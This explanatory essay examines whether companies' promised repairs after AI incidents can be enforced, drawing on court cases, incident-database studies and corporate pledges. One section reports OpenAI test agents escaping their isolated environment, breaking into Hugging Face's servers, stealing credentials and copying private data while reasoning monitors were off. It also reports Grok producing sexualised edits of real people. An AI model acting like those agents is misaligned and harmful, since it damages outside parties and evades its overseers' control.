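# Whether promised repairs after AI incidents can be enforced

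## What counts as repair after an AI incident, and what makes it enforceable

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Afterwards, the company behind the system may apologise, change the system, withdraw a feature or rewrite a policy, and it usually tells the public. Whether anyone can make the company do what it announced, and keep doing it a year later, depends more on law and institutions than on technology.

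The definition shortens one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued in May 2024. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, as quoted by the research blog beSpacific, covers both direct and indirect harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls potential dangers "AI hazards", and these include near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines an incident by its effects. Neither definition requires anyone to be at fault. A company can therefore have an incident without having broken any law, which is one reason so much of what follows an incident is voluntary.

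A reparative action is anything done after an incident to acknowledge the harm, assign responsibility for it, remedy it or prevent a repeat. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) takes these four goals from theories of justice and calls them acknowledgment, attribution, remedy and reform. Public statements and protests acknowledge the harm, while investigations and lawsuits help assign responsibility. Remedies are fines or compensation, and reforms include redesigning a system, retiring it, or changing a law or company policy.

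"Reparative" is a generous word for some of these responses, because Xiao and colleagues' category of company statements includes denials and justifications as well as apologies. In one of their examples, Tesla answered a lawsuit over a crash by releasing vehicle logs that pointed to driver error. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, put denial in its own category and argue that it can prolong people's exposure to harm by withholding the information that regulators and courts need to act.

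Follow-through means carrying out an announced reparative action and keeping it in place. Keeping it in place hardly matters for an apology or a refund, which is complete once the company has apologised or paid. It matters for reform, because a safeguard prevents nothing after the company removes it. Reform is also harder to observe. Popchanovska and colleagues, who classify responses from media reports, warn that a reported response may be only an announced commitment, and they do not verify that anyone carried it out. Xiao and colleagues point out that when a company retires a harmful feature, nothing obliges it to explain the decision or stick to it, and a similar feature may return in another form.

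### From promise to duty

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law, contract or order obliges the company to keep. A duty is something that one of those three requires the company to do. Legislation binds everyone within its scope, usually before anything has gone wrong. A contract binds the parties who signed it, and an order from a court or regulator binds the company it names. The same wording, such as "We will monitor our test runs", can be a voluntary commitment on a company blog and a duty in a court order.

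Even a legally binding duty is not enough if it requires the wrong thing. New York City requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and to publish audits of it. The law does not require them to act on what the audits find, as Xiao and colleagues observe, so an employer who publishes a damning audit and changes nothing has still complied.

For an announced repair to be enforceable, five conditions have to hold:

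1. There is a specific duty, meaning an act that an observer could recognise as done or not done. Without one, nearly any activity passes for compliance.
2. Someone is entitled to demand it, such as a regulator, the other party to a contract, or a claimant whom a court will hear. Without such a person, a breach produces complaints and nothing more.
3. There is a way to check it. Without one, the person with the right to demand the repair never learns when to use that right.
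4. Breach has a cost. Without one, the company keeps the promise for as long as keeping it is convenient.
5. The duty lasts through changes of policy or owner. Without that, the company can comply until attention moves elsewhere and then lawfully stop.

The checklist is this reference's own. No statute sets it out, and a lawyer might well divide the subject differently. It measures only enforceability, which doesn't settle whether a company will keep a promise or whether the promise matters. Companies do keep promises that nobody could enforce, and an enforceable duty can be trivial.

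### An $812 example

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, contains both an enforceable repair and an unenforceable one. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights to Toronto and back. The airline's chatbot wrongly stated that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, passengers could not apply after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied within the 90 days, and spent the following months trying to get a partial refund.

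Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 within 14 days: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

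That order meets all five conditions. The sum is exact, and Moffatt could demand it and would know whether the airline had paid. Once filed, the order has the force of an order of the Provincial Court of British Columbia, and interest accrues if payment is late. A later change to the airline's chatbot policy would not cancel the debt.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and, in the tribunal's paraphrase, said that the airline "had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot". Xiao and colleagues describe Air Canada as having promised to update the system so that the error would not recur, but the recorded statement is hardly a promise. It fails the first condition because it commits the airline to no particular change or date. It also fails the other four.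 Moffatt had no evident right to demand the update and no way to see whether the airline had made it, and Air Canada would have owed nothing for leaving the chatbot alone or for correcting it and then reverting to the old version.

The tribunal did not order the airline to fix its chatbot. Where its statute permits, it can order a party to do something or to stop doing something, but Moffatt had asked for a refund of about $880, and the orders concern only money. Having to pay may still give the airline some reason to fix the chatbot, since the next misled passenger could bring the same claim. But that pressure depends on passengers who notice the error and think a few hundred dollars is worth months of correspondence and a tribunal filing, and each of them has to be harmed first.

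### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the same problem arose on a far larger scale. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning that each model could use software tools to pursue a long task with little human direction. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. There the agents ran code on production servers, took credentials and copied private data. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and no human had directed any of these actions.

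Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had gained access to some of the company's internal datasets and several of its credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it had contacted law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model the system had used. Hugging Face later found that five customer datasets had been accessed, according to Xinhua's summary in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint described in the same article says that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

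OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. In that first post, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all running with reduced safeguards for the test. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that it had deactivated the unreleased model and that the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident.

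OpenAI published the fullest account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report. Unlike the July post, this account disclosed that a team inside OpenAI had noticed as early as late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, adds that responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. OpenAI also conceded that the monitoring software it used elsewhere, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, had not been running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

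### What OpenAI promised

The July post listed five actions. Three dealt with the immediate aftermath: investigating with Hugging Face, reporting a software flaw to the vendor, and giving Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models for its own defence. The other two were tighter controls on research infrastructure while the company patched the flaws, and stronger protections around future training and testing. OpenAI also promised to publish a technical report, and said that outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

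Both reports appeared on 26 August, about five weeks after the first disclosure. OpenAI kept those promises voluntarily, and they were easy to verify because anyone could see whether the reports had been published. The safeguards OpenAI announced the same day are mostly invisible from outside.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI committed to in August 2026 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | More isolated test environments, and more controls between risky workloads and the internet | When the work will be complete |
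| Monitoring | Required for all training by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's capability use tools; wider still for the coming Astra models | Whether the requirement can change without notice |
| The 30-minute rule | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false | What follows if they don't |
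| Incident response plan | Clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond, and who may stop or restart a run | The rules themselves, still in development |
| Largest planned training run | On hold during smaller tests, until there is more evidence that the models behave as intended | How much evidence is enough |

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. The monitoring requirement and the 30-minute rule are specific enough that an inspector with access could tell whether OpenAI was following them. Others are closer to statements of intent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists under "Changes made" several measures that the company "is developing", including the tool for quickly halting evaluations across the company. Under the same heading, the report sets a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model can use tools.

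The hold on the largest training run shows how little a company commits to when its promise has no fixed duration. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI announced that it had restarted the run on 28 August, two days after the post that described it as on hold. This was not necessarily a breach, because OpenAI had tied the hold to further evidence and may have had that evidence by then. But it had published no threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it ended the hold because the evidence was sufficient or because the hold had become inconvenient.

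### Who could demand the safeguards

OpenAI named two internal reviewers for the August safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The committee's powers rest on more than OpenAI's goodwill. In October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, agreeing not to object to the company's restructuring, subject to a list of terms. The terms let the committee require safety measures, including halting a model's release, and require OpenAI to give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to that authority. Unlike a blog post, the memorandum gives disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and ends only if both sides consent in writing.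 However, it predates the break-in and contains none of the August safeguards. Its nearest general term, that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", is so loose that it would be hard to breach.

That leaves the committee to insist on the safeguards itself. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for the work. All except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

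Outsiders have begun going to court. An AI safety group sued OpenAI in September (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It wants a judge to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the case has no merit. California also seeks binding orders in its own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in November (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). But if OpenAI decided that the 30-minute rule was slowing its research and quietly dropped it, who would find out, and who could make the company restore it?

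## How often each kind of repair happens

After an AI incident, the company responsible is far more likely to make a statement than to change its system. Xiao and colleagues found a statement from the responsible party in 51% of the incidents they studied, a technical change in 11% and compensation in 6%. These figures count responses that somebody, usually a journalist, reported. Nobody checked whether the repairs existed, so the figures can't show whether a safeguard like OpenAI's 30-minute rule stays in place. They are more useful for showing which repairs companies announce and who decides on them.

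### What followed 1,060 incidents

The incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-maintained collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Each entry has a summary and links to news coverage. Xiao and colleagues used all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024.

Three researchers first read the entries and noted by hand what was done in response to each incident and who did it. Many cases ended with a general statement or a vague promise to investigate, so a random sample would have contained few actual repairs. The researchers instead selected the 671 incidents with a tangible outcome, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation that produced results. They drew 200 of these at random and used them to build a taxonomy of ten kinds of action. They then checked another 20 incidents and found no new kinds.

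GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then applied the taxonomy to the full set. It read each entry's summary and linked articles, listed who had done what, and marked which of the ten actions were present. One incident could count towards several actions.

| Action | Incidents | Share | Who acted most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party ("perpetrators' communication") | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
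| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and other government bodies (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Repercussions, such as fines, bans, criminal charges and dismissals | 114 | 11% | Regulators and other government bodies (101) |
| Design change | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) |
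| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and other government bodies (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Discontinuation | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

Human coders checked the model's work on 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of action. The model agreed with them in 87% of cases on whether the action had occurred and in 79% on who had taken it. The coders agreed with one another in 93% and 90% of cases. That is enough to establish that statements far outnumber redesigns, but the results are less reliable for the rare categories. On discontinuation, the model agreed with the coders in 17 of 20 cases. The published scores suggest that it marked ten of the 20 as discontinuations and that the coders rejected three of those. At that rate, about 14 of the 47 discontinuations would be mistakes, although the model may also have missed some real ones.

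### Who decides on a repair

Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes and 39 of the 47 discontinuations. Regulators and other government bodies imposed 101 of the 114 repercussions, but they initiated design changes in only 0.8% of all incidents and discontinuations in 0.6%.

That leaves companies much discretion. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, LinkedIn revised a name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias. They observe that companies typically make such changes without outside oversight. Unless something obliged LinkedIn to keep the revision, the company could later undo it.

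A penalty alone doesn't always change the AI system or how it is used. When Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition without authorisation, the fine made the conduct more expensive but did not itself add a safeguard. Some penalties do require changes. The US Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and required new oversight measures. But both kinds of penalty usually depend on existing law, such as privacy or safety rules, so an incident that broke no law rarely leads to one.

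The figure of 109 out of 112 may overstate how often companies acted freely, because the coding records who acted, and a company may act because a regulator is about to. Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles after regulators raised concerns about a driving mode, and a recall like that can be coded as the company's action even though the company had little choice. The counts show that companies nearly always carry out the repair, but not how many design changes they made under such pressure or whether they were free to refuse.

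The people harmed have much less say. They protest and sue, but Xiao and colleagues recorded no incident in which they initiated a design change, recall, discontinuation or policy change. Different groups seldom worked on a repair together. In 304 incidents, more than one group took part in the same kind of action, but most often this was investigating (127), suing (65) or making statements (55).

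Anyone quoting the paper should also know that some of its figures conflict. Its table of categories puts removals and recalls under reform, while the text discusses them under remedy. It gives the share of incidents with some reform as 28% in one place and 22% in another. The two problems are probably connected. Design changes, discontinuations and changes of law or policy add up to 238, which is 22% of the incidents even if no incident had more than one of them. The 28% therefore has to include removals. (The passage with the 22% figure mentions product recalls too, so the confusion isn't fully resolved.)

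Whether a removal counts as reform depends on what the company removed. Taking down a fake video ends that harm but leaves the generator running, whereas a recall can change how thousands of cars drive. If removals are not counted, fewer than a quarter of the incidents led to anything that might prevent a repeat. Some of those repairs are debatable too, since Xiao and colleagues cite research on abandoned algorithms that criticises withdrawal as a way of avoiding a proper redesign.

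Xiao and colleagues write that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often than the people directly affected, but their own counts show the opposite. Affected users sued in 84 incidents and affected non-users in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. These counts don't measure what any group gained by suing.

### A larger count from three repositories

Popchanovska and colleagues searched more widely, using 9,705 entries from three databases. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers incidents from world news in near real time, supplied 7,027. AIAAIC supplied 1,478, and the AI Incident Database, whose editors review public submissions, supplied 1,200. For each entry, they took the first linked news article and had the language model GPT-5-mini list the responses described in it. The model found no response, or no AI incident, in 2,803 articles. A formatting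 fault lost nine more entries, which left 6,893 to classify.

Popchanovska and colleagues began with a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that sorts 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks. Most are steps an organisation can plan in advance, such as testing or staged release. The news articles also described courts, regulators and customers taking action against companies, and companies denying that anything was wrong, so the researchers added four categories for responses the taxonomy lacked or covered only in part.

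| Added category | What it covers | Share of classified entries, by repository |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Disabling a feature, withdrawing a system, pausing its use in one country | 20–25% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, prosecutions, investigations by regulators, orders, fines | 34–45% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, settlements, removal from app stores | 13–16% |
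| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act, staying silent about a known harm | 3–4% |

At least one of the four appears in 53–62% of the classified entries, depending on the repository. Comparing these percentages with Xiao and colleagues' can't show that legal action has become more common, because Popchanovska and colleagues count only entries in which an article reported some response, while Xiao and colleagues divide by all 1,060 incidents. The two studies also share a source, and an incident that appears in all three repositories can count three times in the larger study.

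Press coverage also distorts the mix of recorded responses. Lawsuits and fines are public and get reported, while engineering fixes usually aren't public and companies that ignore complaints rarely get coverage for it. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore expect their data to overstate legal and financial responses and understate avoidance. The share of entries with no extracted response also varied by source, from 5% for the AI Incident Database to 18% for AIAAIC and 35% for the OECD monitor. Differences that large probably have more to do with how each repository selects articles than with how companies behave.

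Responses are hard to label consistently. Two people independently labelled 300 entries from the same instructions and chose exactly the same labels for only 81. The model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. This supports using the labels for broad patterns, though the model and both annotators were given only the category names, without definitions.

### Why neither study measures follow-through

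News articles about incidents often mix what a company has done with what it says it will do. In one example from Popchanovska and colleagues, the model extracted nine responses from an article on disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app. The list included both YouTube's removal of more than 50 user channels and its statement that thousands of people would be working around the clock to flag content. The method could not check whether those people ever started work.

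The authors warn that journalists often describe plans and completed actions in the same language, so telling them apart would require other sources, such as follow-up reporting. Extraction can blur the difference further. When Popchanovska and colleagues had another language model compare 375 extracted statements with their source articles, 87% were faithful. Most of the rest had lost the article's hedging or attribution, wording that can distinguish "the company fixed it" from "the company says it will fix it".

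Relying on one article per entry makes it easy to miss a reversal. Two of the repositories include an early 2023 incident in which the technology site CNET published AI-written articles containing errors and phrasing copied from other publishers, but each repository links to a different article about it. According to one, CNET's parent company had temporarily paused AI-generated articles. According to the other, CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to generate articles, and by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. A researcher who read only about the pause would record it without learning how long it lasted. In this case, even the pause went unrecorded in the classification, because neither entry was labeled with a corrective or restrictive action.

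This problem affected Xiao and colleagues less, since they used every article linked to an entry. But someone has to keep adding links, and the repositories' editors have other priorities. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to keep an incident's description to about 500 characters and to avoid turning it into "a rolling news digest". Editors may add notes on later developments, such as a correction or the restoration of a system, but they don't have to. That policy is sensible for an archive of incidents, but it means that a record with no mention of a reversal is very weak evidence that a repair lasted.

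In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database describes searching for reports until new articles stop adding anything interesting or time runs out. Such a search could easily miss the quiet return of a feature a year later, even if a journalist had noticed it.

The AI Incident Database has also tried to collect companies' own accounts. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses, which its *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* describes as public statements from the organisation or person allegedly responsible. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found tagged responses in only 48. Of the tagged reports, 97% did not fit the definition. Many recorded what victims, campaigners or legislators had done. Others contained a remark that a journalist or regulator had extracted from the company, often one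 that blamed somebody else.

Only five reports were official statements that the company had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. In these statements the companies expressed an intention to improve, but according to Richards and colleagues they communicated nothing about what they were learning or would do differently. (Atherton and McGregor now define a response as a concrete action by anyone, which is closer to what editors had been tagging all along.)

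Companies have better information than the press does. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that they keep it private because a claimant's lawyer would want a frank written account of how a system hurt someone. He founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared pool of data, but after eight years they have not done so on the scale he wanted. Many companies collect bug reports and user complaints internally. Those records might show whether an engineer made the promised fix, but outside researchers can't normally see them.

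### What a study of follow-through would look like

To measure how often companies keep their promised repairs, researchers would need to track promises instead of incidents. They would take a broad sample of incidents and record every repair each company announced, with its original wording and any deadline. Before checking whether the repairs happened, they would decide what counts as keeping each promise, even the loosely worded ones.

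The researchers' method would depend on the repair. They could ask Air Canada's chatbot again whether a passenger can claim the bereavement fare after travelling. For a withdrawn feature, they could try to use it and look for the same function under another name. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be much harder to check, because they would need internal records of alerts and of what staff did next. If they couldn't get such records, they should report the promise as impossible to check and keep it in the total. Otherwise, the results would cover only repairs that are easy to see, which companies may well handle more carefully.

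The researchers would have to check each repair at set intervals for a couple of years, and again whenever the product changed hands or the company rewrote the relevant policy. A single check at six months would miss a safeguard's removal at eight. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients stay well after treatment, would suit this work because it can include patients who leave the study early. Similarly, some products will shut down for unrelated reasons before anyone can tell whether the fix would have lasted.

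The most important comparison here is between voluntary repairs and those that a law, contract or order required. Regulators don't choose their cases at random, and if they pursue the worst incidents or the least cooperative companies, a simple comparison could make orders look useless. Comparing similar repairs after similar harms would reduce that problem but not remove it.

The small number of cases would also be a problem. Suppose researchers followed up all 47 of Xiao and colleagues' discontinuations and found that nine of the features had returned. That is 19%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. Splitting the 47 into voluntary and compelled withdrawals would leave even fewer cases in each group. A useful study would probably need to combine several kinds of repair, or collect new cases for years.

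Better records would make the work easier. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate. It also proposes cataloguing AI systems before anything goes wrong, so that researchers could follow them over their lifetimes. Such a catalogue would especially help with reversals, because it is hard to tell that an old feature has come back without a record of what it did.

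Popchanovska and colleagues plan to link responses to later outcomes, such as whether similar incidents recur and how long the harm continues. That would be valuable for measuring whether repairs work, but someone would still have to inspect a promised safeguard to learn whether the company kept its promise. A company can keep a safeguard in place for years without it preventing any incidents, and incidents can also stop because users have left.

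## What happens to voluntary withdrawals and fixes

The evidence on what happens to voluntary repairs comes from individual cases that a journalist or researcher chose to revisit, so failures are probably over-represented. A repair can fail because the company brings the function back, the fix covers only part of the problem, the product passes to a new owner, or the harm continues after the system is gone. The cases also show how easily the public can believe a company promised more than it did.

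### Facial recognition since 2020

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on their sales of facial recognition software. Meta, Facebook's owner, followed in November 2021, though the four companies gave up quite different things.

In a letter to Congress, IBM (2020) announced that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". It also opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. Meyer (2020) described the announcement more simply in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, calling it the boldest move yet by a big technology firm.

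Three years later, IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM would build a system for matching fingerprints and, in later stages, faces. Police and immigration officials would use it to compare one person's photo with a database of many people's photos. In September 2020, IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses.

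IBM denied breaking its promise. Its spokesman told Wilding that the company still didn't offer general purpose facial recognition, and that the Home Office system couldn't process video, which is typically needed to pick a face out of a crowd. Campaigners at Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK disagreed, and Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that some observers thought any one-to-many matching violated the 2020 commitments. The dispute can't be resolved from the letter because IBM never defined "general purpose". A system built to order for one government department is arguably not general purpose, even if it searches many faces. On that reading, IBM kept its promise, since it had never promised to leave facial recognition altogether.

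The Home Office's contract with IBM runs for five years, with options for up to three more, UKAuthority reported. The Home Office can require IBM to deliver the facial matching it is paying for, but nobody can enforce the letter. IBM's web post of the letter apparently disappeared in early 2022, according to TechSpot, which checked archived copies of the site.

Amazon promised less than IBM. In June 2020 it announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to give Congress time to regulate the technology. It exempted organisations that use the software to find trafficking victims and missing children. Congress passed no such regulation that year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely (American Civil Liberties Union [ACLU], 2021).

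In 2023 an Amazon spokeswoman confirmed to Wilding that the moratorium was still in place. She said it covered police departments' use of one feature, face comparison, "in connection with criminal investigations". That wording doesn't cover immigration agencies or police work outside criminal investigations. Microsoft's policy had a similar gap. It prohibited use by state and local police in the United States but, as its spokeswoman quoted it, didn't mention federal agencies. Because Amazon's moratorium has no end date, Amazon can end it at any time.

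Meta's promise was the most concrete. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), the company's vice-president for AI, announced that Meta would shut down Facebook's Face Recognition system and delete more than a billion people's facial templates, the stored data it used to recognise them. He left open other uses, including identity checks, fraud prevention and unlocking devices. He wrote that Meta would keep exploring facial recognition that runs on a person's own device and would "continue to be public about intended use".

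When Meta began testing facial recognition in October 2024 to catch scam adverts that used celebrities' faces, it relied on an exception it had announced three years earlier. Its smart glasses are a harder case. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found code in the glasses' companion app for an unreleased feature called NameTag, apparently designed to identify people in front of the camera. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports WIRED's finding that Meta had added core components as early as January. The feature didn't appear to be enabled, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report but denied that the two were connected, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

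None of this shows that Meta revived the Facebook system, or that the glasses ever identified a stranger for a customer. There is a stronger case that Meta broke its promise to be public about intended use, because it was telling the public that it had made no final decision about facial recognition while the components were on customers' phones. Its best defence is that an unfinished feature has no intended use yet, and the 2021 post doesn't specify when exploration becomes a plan.

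A function can also survive because the vendor keeps offering it after a customer withdraws. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. They discuss PredPol, a product police departments used to predict crime. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Palo Alto also dropped its contract, but public records requests revealed that dozens of other US cities still had one. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property, and it was still maintaining versions of the algorithms when Johnson and colleagues wrote. They count 24 of their 40 systems as abandoned, but they include any system that at least one customer gave up.

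### Grok's image limits

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to edit photographs of women and sometimes children into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. On 9 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, with regulators in several countries already investigating, X announced a block on using that account to edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block also applied to paying subscribers. X said it would also stop users generating such images in places where they were illegal.

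Reuters tested whether the limits worked and published its results in February. Nine of its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to alter them, often telling it that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts on 14–16 January and for 29 of 43 on 27–28 January.

The first round overlapped with the announcement, so the second is the fairer test. In the second round, 67% of the prompts still worked, down from 82%, but the drop could be chance with samples this small. The reporters chose their prompts to probe for failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary user would succeed. But rival chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests, so the technology for refusing them clearly existed.

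Reuters also found that Grok's public account was producing fewer such images, so X may have done roughly what it announced. But the main block applied to the account that answers posts on X, and the reporters could still get the images from the Grok chatbot. Which of the two a stranger used makes little difference to the person whose photograph was altered.

A few reporters with accounts could check this repair within days. But xAI can change Grok at any time, so a result from January is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves months later.

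### Character.AI and its next owner

Character.AI is a service where people chat with AI characters. In October 2025, while several families were suing the company over harm to their children, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day. It also said it would introduce age checks.

Less than a year later, on 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell or license its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows. Sales on those terms let a buyer take a business without most of the seller's old liabilities. A voluntary safety policy isn't even a liability, so the buyer doesn't have to follow it unless the contract or the court's order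 requires it.

On 2 December the company announced the auction results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the brand, website, apps and AI models. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

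In October, 39 states and Washington, D.C., together with the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on whether Character.AI could sell user data and on what terms. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), citing the legal news service MLex, reports that the judge did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. The states also proposed nine conditions on user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft sale contract and asked whether the judge's sale order could include them instead.

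| Commitment | Where it stood in early December 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and data of under-18s stay out of the sale | A term of the transaction | The parties and, once the judge approves the sale, the bankruptcy court |
| The buyer will maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards" | A sentence in the seller's announcement | Nobody, unless the contract or sale order repeats it |
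| No open-ended chat for under-18s | Character.AI's own policy, which the announcement doesn't mention | Nobody, unless the contract or sale order includes it |
| The states' nine conditions on user data | Requests, all missing from the draft contract of early November | The bankruptcy court, if the judge adds them to the sale order |

The one specific duty in the announcement therefore concerns data, not the product. It determines which accounts move to the new owner, but it doesn't stop that owner from letting a 15-year-old open a new account and chat without limits. The states' nine conditions also deal with user data, so the chat ban would stay voluntary even if the states won all of them. The new owner would have to follow legislation on children and chatbots, as any operator does, but the chat ban was the old company's own decision.

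The exclusion also depends on how accurately Character.AI knows its users' ages. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the states count more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

The timetable gave outsiders little chance to examine the buyer. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI put it forward the next day as the opening bidder for the app and user data. The company's notice set 18 November as the deadline for general objections to the sale. The judge later made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. Dupré reported this on 27 November, four days before the auction. After the auction, objectors can still challenge things such as how the company ran it and any changes to an opening bidder's contract. They can also challenge the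 choice of winner, unless the winner was an approved opening bidder, as Smirks and Pangs was.

Excluding minors' accounts from Character.AI's bankruptcy sale may not remove what its models learned from them. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because the company may have had no legal right to some of the data. He also quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and told the tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me". A British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said, but a Delaware bankruptcy judge does not have to follow that decision.

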